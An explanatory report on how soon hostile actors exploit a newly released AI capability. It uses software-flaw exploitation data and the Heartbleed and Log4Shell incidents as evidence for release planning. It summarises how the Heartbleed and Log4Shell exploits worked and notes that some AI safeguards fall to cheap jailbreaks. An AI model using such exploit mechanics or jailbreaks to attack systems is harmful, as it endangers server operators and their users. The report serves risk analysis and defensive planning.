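# Whether hostile actors would exploit a new AI capability from its first release, and how to plan for it

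## The question, the actors and the dates that matter

AI developers sometimes release a model that can do something earlier models could not, such as finding security flaws in large programs with little human help. Most people who use it have ordinary purposes, but a few may be hostile actors, meaning states, criminal groups, terrorist groups or individuals who intend to use a capability to cause harm. How soon hostile actors can act matters because a developer or government can hold a model back, give it first to people who defend computer systems, or release it to everyone at once. If hostile actors are ready on the day of first release, protection has to be in place beforehand, but if they need months, defenders can do much of their work afterwards.

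First release means the first day anyone outside the developer can use a model. Access that day may be limited to a few chosen organisations or open to the public, and a claim about "day one" is hard to judge without knowing which.

Developers were already worrying about this in 2025. That December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach "high" cyber capability, the second-highest level in its own rules, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. The question became urgent in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* singled out the model and warned that attackers would use newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'* that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned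 that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away.

### Three claims that often run together

"Hostile actors will exploit it from the first day" can mean that someone will try, that someone will succeed, or that the success will cause serious harm. People often cite evidence of attempts as if it proved serious harm. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware. This is good evidence of attempts, but a count of banned accounts does not show how many break-ins followed or how much harm they caused.

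A simple formula keeps the claims apart. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The claim about trying concerns N, and it is a weak claim, since a single attempt makes it true. With a well-known model open to the whole public, it would be surprising if nobody tried something on the first day.

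P is more demanding. An attacker breaking into a company network has to get through every phase of the intrusion, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each phase. If there are ten phases with a 90% chance each, the whole attack works about 35% of the time. A model that raises one phase to 99% increases the total only to 38%, while a model that raises all ten increases it to 90%. Help with a single phase may therefore change little, unless the attacker always failed at that phase before.

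Two US state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, offer a measure of what counts as "serious" harm. They define a catastrophic risk as one contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In their central calculations, Anterola and colleagues hold h, the harm per success, fixed and let AI change only N and P, so their totals depend on an assumption about how bad each success would be.

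Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split N further, into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time raised expected harm in seven, with no single factor accounting for most of the increase. Both models use yearly totals, so a burst of attacks in the first week gives the same result as an equal number spread over twelve months. The models can therefore help assess whether a release is dangerous, but judging how soon attacks would follow requires evidence from actual cases.

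### Four kinds of hostile actor

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, ranks attackers on a five-step scale by their staff, time and money. RAND built the scale for attempts to steal secrets from AI companies, so it is a rough guide to anything else, but it helps in comparing attackers' resources.

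**States** have the most resources. A routine operation by a leading cyber power takes around 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the top countries can run more than a hundred of these annually. A top-priority operation may take 1,000 specialists and $1 billion. States also have legal cover and access to communications networks. RAND pointed out in its earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a state that already has tools and infrastructure pays far less than the full price for one more attack. States use these resources regularly. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that about three quarters had links to states. However, a state may lack a reason to strike on a particular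 day and, in some cases, access to the newest foreign models.

**Organised criminals** are smaller but can be just as ready. RAND's benchmark is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million and major attack infrastructure already running. Such groups have intended victims and ways of turning access into money. An earlier NCSC assessment put organised cybercrime groups in the same band as capable states and the companies that sell to them. Criminals lack state protection, and few have the staff to build their own advanced AI. Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to stay with states that can pay for data and expertise, while most other groups rely on tools made by others.

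**Terrorist groups** are harder to rank. RAND's scale puts the well-resourced ones level with crime syndicates, which may overstate their computer skills. They have intent, money and organisation, but not necessarily anyone who can break into a network. UNCCT and UNICRI, two United Nations bodies that work on terrorism and crime, listed drones, virtual currencies and social media as technologies terrorists had adopted, and thought it "remains to be seen" whether AI would follow. Some groups have since adopted AI, at least for support work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, cites terrorist groups that used models to help with combat and day-to-day operations. Groups can also buy some of the skills they lack. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a market where extremists can buy ready-made criminal tools and services.

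**Lone individuals** have the fewest resources. In RAND's categories, an amateur spends several days and up to $1,000 and starts with no infrastructure, while a professional working alone spends several weeks and up to $10,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some lone individuals have already used AI models to plan shootings and bombings. Insiders are an exception, and RAND ranks a disgruntled employee with the crime syndicates because access to the target can substitute for nearly every other resource.

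A well-resourced actor is a hostile actor that already has staff, money, infrastructure and targets. Most states and many criminal groups qualify, and they are the obvious candidates to use a new AI model on the day it is released. They may also gain the least from it. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, observes that company safety rules mostly concern uplift to low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced ones, even though those attackers may be able to do the greatest harm. Anyone who considers only novices will tend to conclude that the threat develops slowly. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so well-resourced actors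 still belong in the analysis.

### Dormant actors

A dormant actor wants to attack but lacks a capability or an opportunity. For example, someone might want to extort a hospital but be unable to write the software, or have the software but no way into the hospital's network. Someone who could attack today but holds back for fear of arrest does not count as dormant, because a more capable model would not remove that fear.

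The security company Sophos describes nearly the same group, attackers with "intent and opportunity but limited means", and expects AI to bring more of them into play. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that published research most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are able enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight helps people already close to the frontier, while working code helps people with much less skill. An AI model that explains its own output and corrects a user's mistakes should help people with even less skill, though how much less needs to be measured.

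Dormant actors are hard to count because they leave no victims or incident reports, and most have never opened an account that a company could ban. Even active attackers are hard to count. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states, so counts of detected operations are too low. Expert judgement does not fill this gap well. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate AI's effect on each part of one attack scenario, and their answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than on the probability of success. Part of that difference arises because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count has no upper limit. Still, the number of people waiting for a capability is one of the least reliable inputs in any forecast about release day.

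### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method or program for using that flaw. Turning a vulnerability into a reliable exploit can take real skill. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before the software's maker has issued a patch, but usage varies. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair methods, calls any flaw a zero-day until the patch appears and an "N-day" afterwards.

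The corresponding protections for AI are weaker. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that a developer uses to stop people misusing a model. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to give answers that its safeguards should block. FAR.AI tested models from several companies and found some defences robust and others open to quick, cheap jailbreaks. The results differed widely between companies and between subjects, and a user blocked by one model can try another.

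### Two sequences of dates

A new AI capability and a software flaw each pass through a series of dates. The software series below follows the one used by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, but adds the flaw's origin at the start.

| An AI capability | Nearest counterpart for a software flaw |
|---|---|
| It exists inside the developer, perhaps before anyone has noticed | Introduced: a programmer writes the faulty code |
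| The developer or an outside evaluator tests for it | Found: someone discovers the flaw |
| Selected users get access | Reported: the finder tells the maker |
| No counterpart | Patched: the maker produces a fix |
| The developer releases the model publicly | Published: everyone can read about the flaw |
| An open-weight model matches it | No close counterpart |
| No counterpart | Installed: users apply the patch |

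The two columns match best in the early rows. In both, a small group learns of something dangerous first and can tell defenders before it tells the public. In software this is called coordinated disclosure. The finder informs the maker privately and publishes only when a fix is ready or a deadline passes. The AI equivalent is defender-first access, also called differential access, in which vetted defenders get a capability before others can use it. This gives them a head start, which is the time until attackers have access to the same capability or an equal one. The resemblance is partly deliberate. Shevlane and Dafoe recall that when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security.

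Neither order is fixed. CERT/CC notes that the phases for a flaw can recur or come out of order. A developer can skip the private stages of a model's release by making it open-weight from the first day, so that anyone can download its parameters.

The table lacks the date most important to the question, that of first hostile use. For software, researchers measure time-to-exploit, the number of days from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, which is negative if exploitation came first. The records behind such figures are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% and patch evidence for under 16%, but found no date for when anyone informed the maker of any of the flaws. Most of the "exploitation" dates were the dates on which a catalogue listed the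 flaw, and 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a backlog, often years after the attacks began. First misuse of an AI model is probably no easier to date, since the developer sees only the accounts it catches and can't see how anyone uses a downloaded copy.

Much AI misuse cannot be patched the way a software flaw can. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing software flaws often favours defenders because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. But when criminals faked a chief executive's voice by telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Safeguards make a general AI capability harder to reach, but they do not remove it.

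A single AI capability can also expose many software flaws at once. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents credited with finding 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. Each flaw needs its own report and patch, which every affected user must install. This is bad for defenders if attackers get the tool first. If defenders get it first, they can use it to find flaws and have them patched, even though the capability itself can't be patched. This is the main argument for giving defenders access first in cybersecurity, but it applies poorly to fields where the weakness is a human body or a social habit.

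A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model after release, whereas nobody can recall the description of a security flaw once it is public. Anterola and colleagues represent this control with a multiplier on harm, set at 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. On their central assumptions, keeping the added expected harm from a model capable of complete network intrusions below $1 billion a year would mean cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They chose those inputs for illustration, and the result depends on an estimate of world cybercrime losses that could be five times too high or half the true figure, so the percentage suggests little more than that restricted access would have to be very restricted. Once the weights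 are open, the developer can no longer restrict access or withdraw the model. As RAND put it, once a model is publicly available, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

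## How quickly software flaws are exploited: what the measurements show

Software offers the best evidence on how soon hostile actors use something new, because security companies have logged attacks on known flaws for many years. Releasing an AI model to the public is like publishing a flaw, so attacks after publication are the closer comparison. Attacks before publication show how much attackers can do with flaws they have found or bought privately.

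### Attacks before disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. Both worked at the security company Symantec, which kept records of the program files downloaded to 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share this data. They started with publicly known flaws and used Symantec's antivirus records to identify the malicious files that exploited each one. They then searched the download records for the earliest appearance of those files. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, someone had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

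The researchers found 18 flaws that were attacked before disclosure. All were disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and 11 had not previously been recorded as zero-days. The secret attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of 312 days and a median of about eight months. Before disclosure, attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws turned up on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied, and attacks on four turned up on only one. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

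The direction of that change is more certain than its size, because the counts before disclosure are downloads and the counts afterwards are antivirus detections. Detection also becomes easier once an antivirus company knows what to look for. The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had listed for the same years, mostly because the malicious files changed form from one victim to the next. Even so, the finding that secret attacks reached few computers makes sense, since each use of an unknown flaw risks exposing it. Attackers no longer have that reason to limit their attacks once the flaw is public.

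### How long a private flaw stays private

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the same period of secrecy from the attackers' side. RAND had obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group code-named BUSBY, whose products governments used. More than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public when the records ended. The flaws were estimated to stay secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5.4 to 8.8 years. About a quarter stayed secret for no more than a year and a half, and another quarter for over nine and a half years.

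In the same data, skilled people took a median of 22 days to build an exploit once they had found a usable flaw. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, 71% took a month or less, and 10% took more than 90 days. A professional team that started work the day a flaw became public and kept this pace would usually finish weeks after that first day. But BUSBY built dependable tools for demanding customers, and a criminal who needs an exploit to work on only some victims may finish sooner.

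Attackers who can't find a flaw themselves can also buy one. Bilge and Dumitras cited market prices of $5,000 to $250,000 for a new flaw, and Ablon and Bogart judged that any serious attacker could probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. A new tool for finding flaws may therefore save well-resourced actors money and time without giving them access to many new targets. It could matter more to dormant actors who lack the money or contacts to buy an exploit.

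### How often two parties find the same flaw

When defenders find a flaw, an attacker may already have it or may find it soon. This is called rediscovery, and its rate affects the value of defender-first access. The more common rediscovery is, the more likely each patch is to remove a flaw that attackers hold or would soon have found, and the more dangerous any delay before the patch becomes.

Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a private stockpile after a year. The rate was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years, so a rediscovery rate means very little unless the period is given.

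*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7%, among 2,679 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all the flaws were rated high or critical. The study counted a rediscovery whenever two different parties reported the same flaw. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, while OpenSSL had only two cases among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures correct an earlier version of the study, which had counted some repeat reports from Google's automatic testing system, or from a single person, as independent discoveries.

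The choice of estimate makes a large practical difference for Android. Herr and colleagues noted that Android had 287 recorded high- and critical-severity flaws in 2016. Other parties would have found about 17 of them at a rediscovery rate of 6%, and about 63 at 21.9%.

The two studies measured different things, which explains much of the gap. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public found flaws that one expert group was keeping secret. Herr and colleagues asked how often two people reported the same flaw to its maker, often in programs that pay for such reports. A flaw that many outside researchers can find is probably easier to find than one a specialist team selects for spying. The RAND estimate also rests on a small sample, because only 127 of the 207 exploits had usable dates.

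Neither study directly measured the overlap between the flaws attackers know about and those defenders know about. Herr and colleagues thought their figures were probably too low, because they could observe a second discovery only until the patch came out and because people who want to exploit a flaw don't report it. Incomplete records lower the count further. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Ablon and Bogart could not get data on the flaws that a government's adversaries hold, so they used public discoveries as a substitute, which they called a weak assumption.

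Both also predate AI models that could search code well. Herr and colleagues pointed out that malicious parties are also more likely to use a tool when it is widely available. If attackers and defenders run the same AI model on the same program, their findings may overlap more than these older rates suggest.

### From 63 days to minus 7

The best-known figures on time-to-exploit come from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Its researchers count the time from the release of the patch. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives Mandiant's averages up to 2022, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the 2023 average. The later values come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's own announcement, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), gives the same estimate for 2025.

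| Period | Mean time-to-exploit | Share of exploited flaws first attacked before a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | – |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

The 44-day figure is about five years old, though people still cite it as if it were current. The 22 seconds in the Help Net Security headline is the median time one criminal group took to hand access to another in 2025, not a time-to-exploit.

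Kutscher takes the figure of −7 to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may well be true, but a negative mean cannot establish it. Suppose that attackers first exploit five flaws at −60, −10, 0, 5 and 30 days from the patch. The mean is

(−60 − 10 + 0 + 5 + 30) / 5 = −7

and the median is 0. Only two of the five attacks came before the patch. If the earliest had started at −10 days instead of −60, the mean would have been +3, although the other four attackers would have done exactly the same things on the same days.

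Mandiant's real data are sensitive in the same way. Its analysis for 2021–2022 covered 246 exploited flaws, seven of which had no patch. The researchers used the end of the year as the end date for those seven. Without that choice, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32, according to Duo. So fewer than 3% of the flaws could move the average by 12 days, twice the change between 2024 and 2025.

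The average can also fall because the mix of attacks changes. If p is the share of exploited flaws first attacked before the patch, b the average time for those flaws and a the average for the rest, then

mean = p × b + (1 − p) × a

If b were −20 days and a were 40 days (both invented values), the mean would be about 3 days with p at 62%, the share in 2021–2022, and −2 days with p at 70%, the share in 2023. The mean falls below zero even though nobody is exploiting published flaws any faster.

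Something similar may have happened between 2020 and 2022, when the mean fell from 44 days to 32, although Mandiant's researchers thought that attacks on already patched flaws might have become slightly slower. The share of zero-days hardly changed, so the fall presumably came from attacks that began longer before the patch, or from a few extreme cases. AI models are an unlikely cause because the fall came too early.

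Better detection can lower the mean too. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that companies have become better at spotting zero-days, so the jump in 2023 may partly reflect attacks that would have gone unnoticed in earlier years. Bilge and Dumitras found that secret attacks between 2008 and 2011 lasted 312 days on average, so exploitation before disclosure was common long before Mandiant's average turned negative. Their figure is compatible with Mandiant's −7 days because they averaged only the zero-days, while Mandiant averages every flaw it knows attackers have used.

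Averages for recent years are also incomplete. If attackers first use a flaw from late 2025 in the summer of 2026, an average published before then cannot include it. Slow cases are the most likely to be missing, so the newest figures make exploitation look somewhat faster than they will once the record is complete. Uncertain dates make it look slower, because the true start may be earlier than the first known attack. Victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

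Time-to-exploit also records only the first attacker. Help Net Security reported that in 2025 several groups exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP patched it in April, and that several suspected Chinese espionage groups began only afterwards. The flaw enters the average as a negative number, although some attackers waited until it was public. The earliest attacker is the right one to count when asking whether anyone will be ready on the first day. But a planner who wants to know how many attackers will arrive, and when, also needs the dates of the later ones, which the average leaves out.

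### The flaws that attackers ignore

Mandiant's averages include only flaws that someone is known to have exploited, 138 of them for 2023, because a flaw that nobody attacks has no time-to-exploit. This selection effect can make exploitation look much more certain than it is. For example, if researchers published 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 50 of them, 35 before the patch, then attackers would have struck before the patch in 70% of exploited cases but only 3.5% of all published flaws.

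Those numbers are invented, but Mandiant's data for 2023 show that even prominent flaws often go unused. There was no known exploitation of 58% of the flaws that received media coverage, or of 72% of the flaws with a published exploit or demonstration of one. Attackers are likely to try these flaws before most others, so the share without known exploitation is probably higher among the rest. Some of the apparently unused flaws will have been exploited without anyone noticing, as happened with the 11 zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras uncovered, but it would take a great many such cases to overturn the conclusion that flaws often go unused.

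A published exploit is a poor sign of an actual attack. An older study by Stefan Frei, described by Bilge and Dumitras, found that 94% of the exploits in public archives were created within 30 days of the flaw's disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras examined files on real computers and found that, excluding zero-days, 42% of the flaws attackers eventually used were attacked within 30 days of disclosure. The two studies covered different flaws and years, but they suggest that many people can write a demonstration exploit quickly, while actual attacks take longer or never come.

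Attackers also have other ways into a network. Exploits were the most common way in during 2025, according to Kutscher, but they accounted for only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. In another 11%, attackers talked their way in by telephone. A criminal who already has a working method that takes little effort has less reason to hurry with a new flaw, even one that is easy to use.

The same selection effect would distort a study of AI releases that included only models with known misuse. The study could measure how quickly misuse began, but not how likely a new model is to be misused at all. Estimating that likelihood would require also counting models with no known misuse.

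### Attacks after the patch

Mandiant counted 41 flaws in 2023 that attackers first used after a patch was released. These are the closer comparison with an AI release. CPO Magazine reports that attackers had used 12% of them (about five) within a day of the patch, 29% (about 12) within a week and 56% (about 23) within a month. Only two remained unused for more than six months.

These attacks have become faster since 2021–2022, when attackers first used 29 of 93 such flaws (31%) within a month and took more than six months to use about a quarter. But the longer record does not show a steady acceleration. Bilge and Dumitras found 42% for 2008–2011, which is between Mandiant's two recent values. The comparison is rough because they counted from disclosure and used antivirus data, while Mandiant counts from the patch and uses tracked attacks. The security company Rapid7, whose work Duo also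 describes, found that attackers had used half the flaws in its sample within seven days of disclosure in 2022. That is much faster than Mandiant's figures for the same period, so the choice of sample can matter as much as the year.

These percentages cover only flaws that attackers eventually used, so the first-day risk for an average published flaw is well below 12%. That is somewhat reassuring for a defender with thousands of programs to patch, but less so for someone responsible for a single product that attackers badly want to break into, because the average flaw is a poor guide to the risk for that product.

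Mandiant's researchers found that neither media attention nor the date on which an exploit was published reliably predicted a fast attack. The difficulty of the attack and the value of the target appeared to matter more, as two flaws from 2023 illustrate. A flaw in WooCommerce Payments, an add-on that handles payments on WordPress websites, was simple to exploit, and opportunistic attackers automated the attack soon after an exploit became available. A flaw in the remote-access software of Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment, attracted immediate attention and published exploits, but an attacker had to corrupt the device's memory in a precise way and get past several layers of protection. A successful attack could open the networks of large organisations, which made it worth the effort for skilled and persistent attackers, but even they took much longer.

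## Heartbleed and Log4Shell: the first days after disclosure

Average exploitation times are calculated from rough dates. The first days of Heartbleed, in April 2014, and Log4Shell, in December 2021, are better documented because researchers were recording internet traffic when each flaw became public. Both flaws were easy to exploit and were in free software that ran on a large share of the world's servers. If attackers can do serious harm on the first day, these two cases should show evidence of it.

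### Heartbleed

Many websites encrypt their connections with a free library called OpenSSL. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with the message's length, and the second sends the message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity. The attacker couldn't choose what came back but could repeat the request.

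A Google employee found Heartbleed on 21 March, and Google patched its own servers that day. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, received a private warning on 31 March. OpenSSL released the fix publicly on 7 April, and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, learned of the flaw only then. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues thought that warning some organizations before others had delayed patching.

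Researchers began scanning for Heartbleed two days after disclosure, when many sites had already patched, so they had to estimate how many had been vulnerable at the start. Among the million most popular websites, 60% of those offering encrypted connections supported the heartbeat, and 91% of these ran server software known to be affected. The upper limit was therefore about 55% of the sites offering encrypted connections. For the lower limit, about 24%, they counted only sites that ran affected software and supported newer encryption standards, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same version as the heartbeat. The scans sent an empty heartbeat that a patched server would ignore, so they never read private data.

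The researchers searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud for attacks before disclosure, and found no attempts before 7 April. This is good evidence against mass scanning in the periods covered, but the flawed version had been available since March 2012 and the recordings missed most of the next two years. An attacker who picked a few targets elsewhere would also have gone unnoticed, and Bilge and Dumitras found that secret attacks usually reach few computers.

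The first attempt in the recordings came 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure, from a computer at the University of Latvia. By the end of April there had been 5,948 attempts from 692 addresses, but 3,980 of these came from two public services that check whether a website is vulnerable. Only seven sources succeeded, against 12 machines in total.

The largest sites patched about as fast as the attempts arrived. After 22 hours, only five of the 100 most popular websites were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none of the top 500 were. Smaller sites were slower, and around two million servers with encrypted connections were still vulnerable after 48 hours. Patching nearly stopped after two weeks, and in early June about 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

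Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether a direct warning would lead more operators to patch. They found contacts for 4,648 operators of vulnerable servers, split them at random and emailed one half nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the operators who had been emailed had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those who had not. All 17 respondents to a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. Their most common explanations were that they did not control the remaining servers or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that publicity alone does not get every system fixed.

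The researchers found little evidence of financial loss. The worst theft they reported from a Bitcoin service was 28 bitcoin, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of BTCJam, which refunded them. That figure covers only one kind of target and does not include passwords or keys stolen without anyone noticing.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) explains how an attack on it works. If a recorded message contained a specially formatted instruction, Log4j carried it out, which could mean fetching a program from another computer and running it. An attacker could put the instruction in the field where a web browser gives its name and wait for the server to log it. This flaw, known as Log4Shell, could give attackers control of a server, whereas Heartbleed let them read its memory.

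The main dates below come from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a government inquiry. Several exact times come from Graham-Cumming and Martinho's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, written for Cloudflare, and from Cloudflare's account of its own response. The time of the first large-scale attacks comes from Burton, Kim and colleagues at the security company Infoblox.

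| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| 29–30 November | Proposed fixes appear on a public website |
| 1–2 December | Earliest known attempts |
| 5 December | The fix enters Log4j's public source code |
| 9 December, 14:06 | The engineer warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service |
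| 9 December, 14:25 | A tweet discloses the flaw |
| 9 December, 14:34 | Cloudflare sees the next attempt |
| 9 December, 16:57 | Cloudflare receives a report of the flaw on one of its own websites |
| 9 December, about 17:30 | Cryptocurrency-mining botnets begin large-scale attacks |
| 10 December | Apache releases the official fix |

Chinese regulators reportedly punished Alibaba Cloud afterwards for telling them too late.

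Graham-Cumming and Martinho stress that the next attempt came only nine minutes after the tweet. But the WeChat post had been up for at least 28 minutes by then, and an attentive reader of Log4j's public code could have worked out the flaw days earlier. Burton and colleagues date the tweet to about 07:00 UTC, which would make the gap more than seven hours. That is probably a time-zone mistake, because the number in the tweet's web address encodes its posting time, which was 14:25 UTC. The attempt was a single request to a gaming website, and nobody knows whether the sender was hostile.

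The attempts of 1 and 2 December are also less alarming than they first looked. The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021) treated them as the first attacks. The company that recorded the earliest activity later told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the activity looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Board, which also examined classified information, found no other confirmed use before 9 December, whether by China, Iran, North Korea, Russia or anyone else. Burton and colleagues found a few apparently successful uses from 30 November onwards, but traced them to bug bounty hunters, who break into companies' systems for a reward. They also suspected that one mining botnet had early knowledge, but only because of a gap of several hours in its traffic, perhaps while its operator added the new exploit.

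### Who made the early attempts

Attempts to find or exploit Log4Shell rose very quickly after disclosure. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) cites a security firm that saw mass scanning within two hours of the exploit's publication, and Cloudflare's count of 400 attempts per second within five days. Many of these attempts came from security companies and system owners looking for vulnerable machines. Akamai, which also carries web traffic, told customers that about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources.

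Criminals who already ran automated attacks were among the quickest to exploit Log4Shell. Paganini (2021), in *Log4Shell was in the wild at least nine days before public disclosure*, reported that two botnets, Mirai and Muhstik, were already using the flaw by 13 December. Other attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, which make money from almost any computer, so they didn't need to choose victims. These groups already had the infrastructure and a way to profit, and needed only a new flaw to exploit. According to Hiesgen and colleagues, Microsoft also saw state groups experimenting with the exploit and adding it to their operations.

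The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Hiesgen and colleagues used network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses where researchers record whatever arrives. Malicious traffic at their American telescope peaked on 19 and 20 December at more than 40,000 events a day, and a single address in Russia sent 80% of those events. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports 704,407 attempts in India between December 2021 and October 2025. More than half of them came in 2023 from six addresses. About 93% of the attempts carried instructions to run commands or download a program, so most were more than harmless checks. None could have succeeded, because a telescope has no software to attack.

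### How much damage followed

By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board had not learned of any significant Log4Shell attack, on critical infrastructure or elsewhere. It found that exploitation was, "somewhat surprisingly", lower than many experts had predicted. Wisniewski's *Log4Shell* similarly reported that, by early January 2022, only a handful of the customers Sophos's response team monitored had faced attempted intrusions through Log4j, and most of those involved cryptocurrency miners.

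More serious attacks followed, but the dated examples are mostly from several weeks later. Sophos saw a wave of attacks on VMware Horizon, a remote desktop product, starting on 19 January, nearly six weeks after disclosure. Another security company told the Board it had investigated several ransomware cases involving the flaw between January and March.

The best-documented harm is the time defenders spent responding. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, roughly 16 people working full time for a year. The Board also heard that the emergency had delayed other work, including fixes for other flaws. A sudden release can therefore take up much of defenders' time even if few attacks succeed.

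Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success (E[H] = N × P × h). N was very large within days, so P or h must have been small, unless much of the harm went unseen.

### Why it was not worse

Wisniewski credits the defenders, who treated the flaw as an emergency and acted together. Burton and colleagues also think the rapid response may have prevented catastrophic losses. They all work for companies that sell security products, but there is evidence to support their view. By 12 December, Cloudflare was blocking an average of 27,439 requests a minute, which protected customers who had not yet patched. Israel's cyber agency counted about three million attempts and told the Board that it dealt quickly with the attacks that succeeded because it had the right staff and resources ready.

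Fast defence can't be the whole explanation, though, because so many systems stayed vulnerable. Sophos saw no fall in the number of vulnerable Log4j files on the computers it protected, and Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 125,000 servers were still potentially vulnerable in December 2023. If patching quickly was all that protected organisations, those that did not patch should have suffered badly. The Board found no sign that they had, although its information was poor.

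Attackers' limited capacity explains more of the timing. Anyone could copy the one-line exploit, but Java programs use Log4j in different ways. The Record's *Most attackers lose interest in Log4Shell* (2022) reports that attackers had to take each program apart, find where it used Log4j and try several versions of the exploit. Few did, because easier flaws appear every week. Coordinated mass attacks usually came only after someone had published working code for a particular product, such as VMware Horizon. The early spike in attempts lasted about three weeks. A few machines can send a lot of automated traffic, so the later peak in India is consistent with most attackers having moved on.

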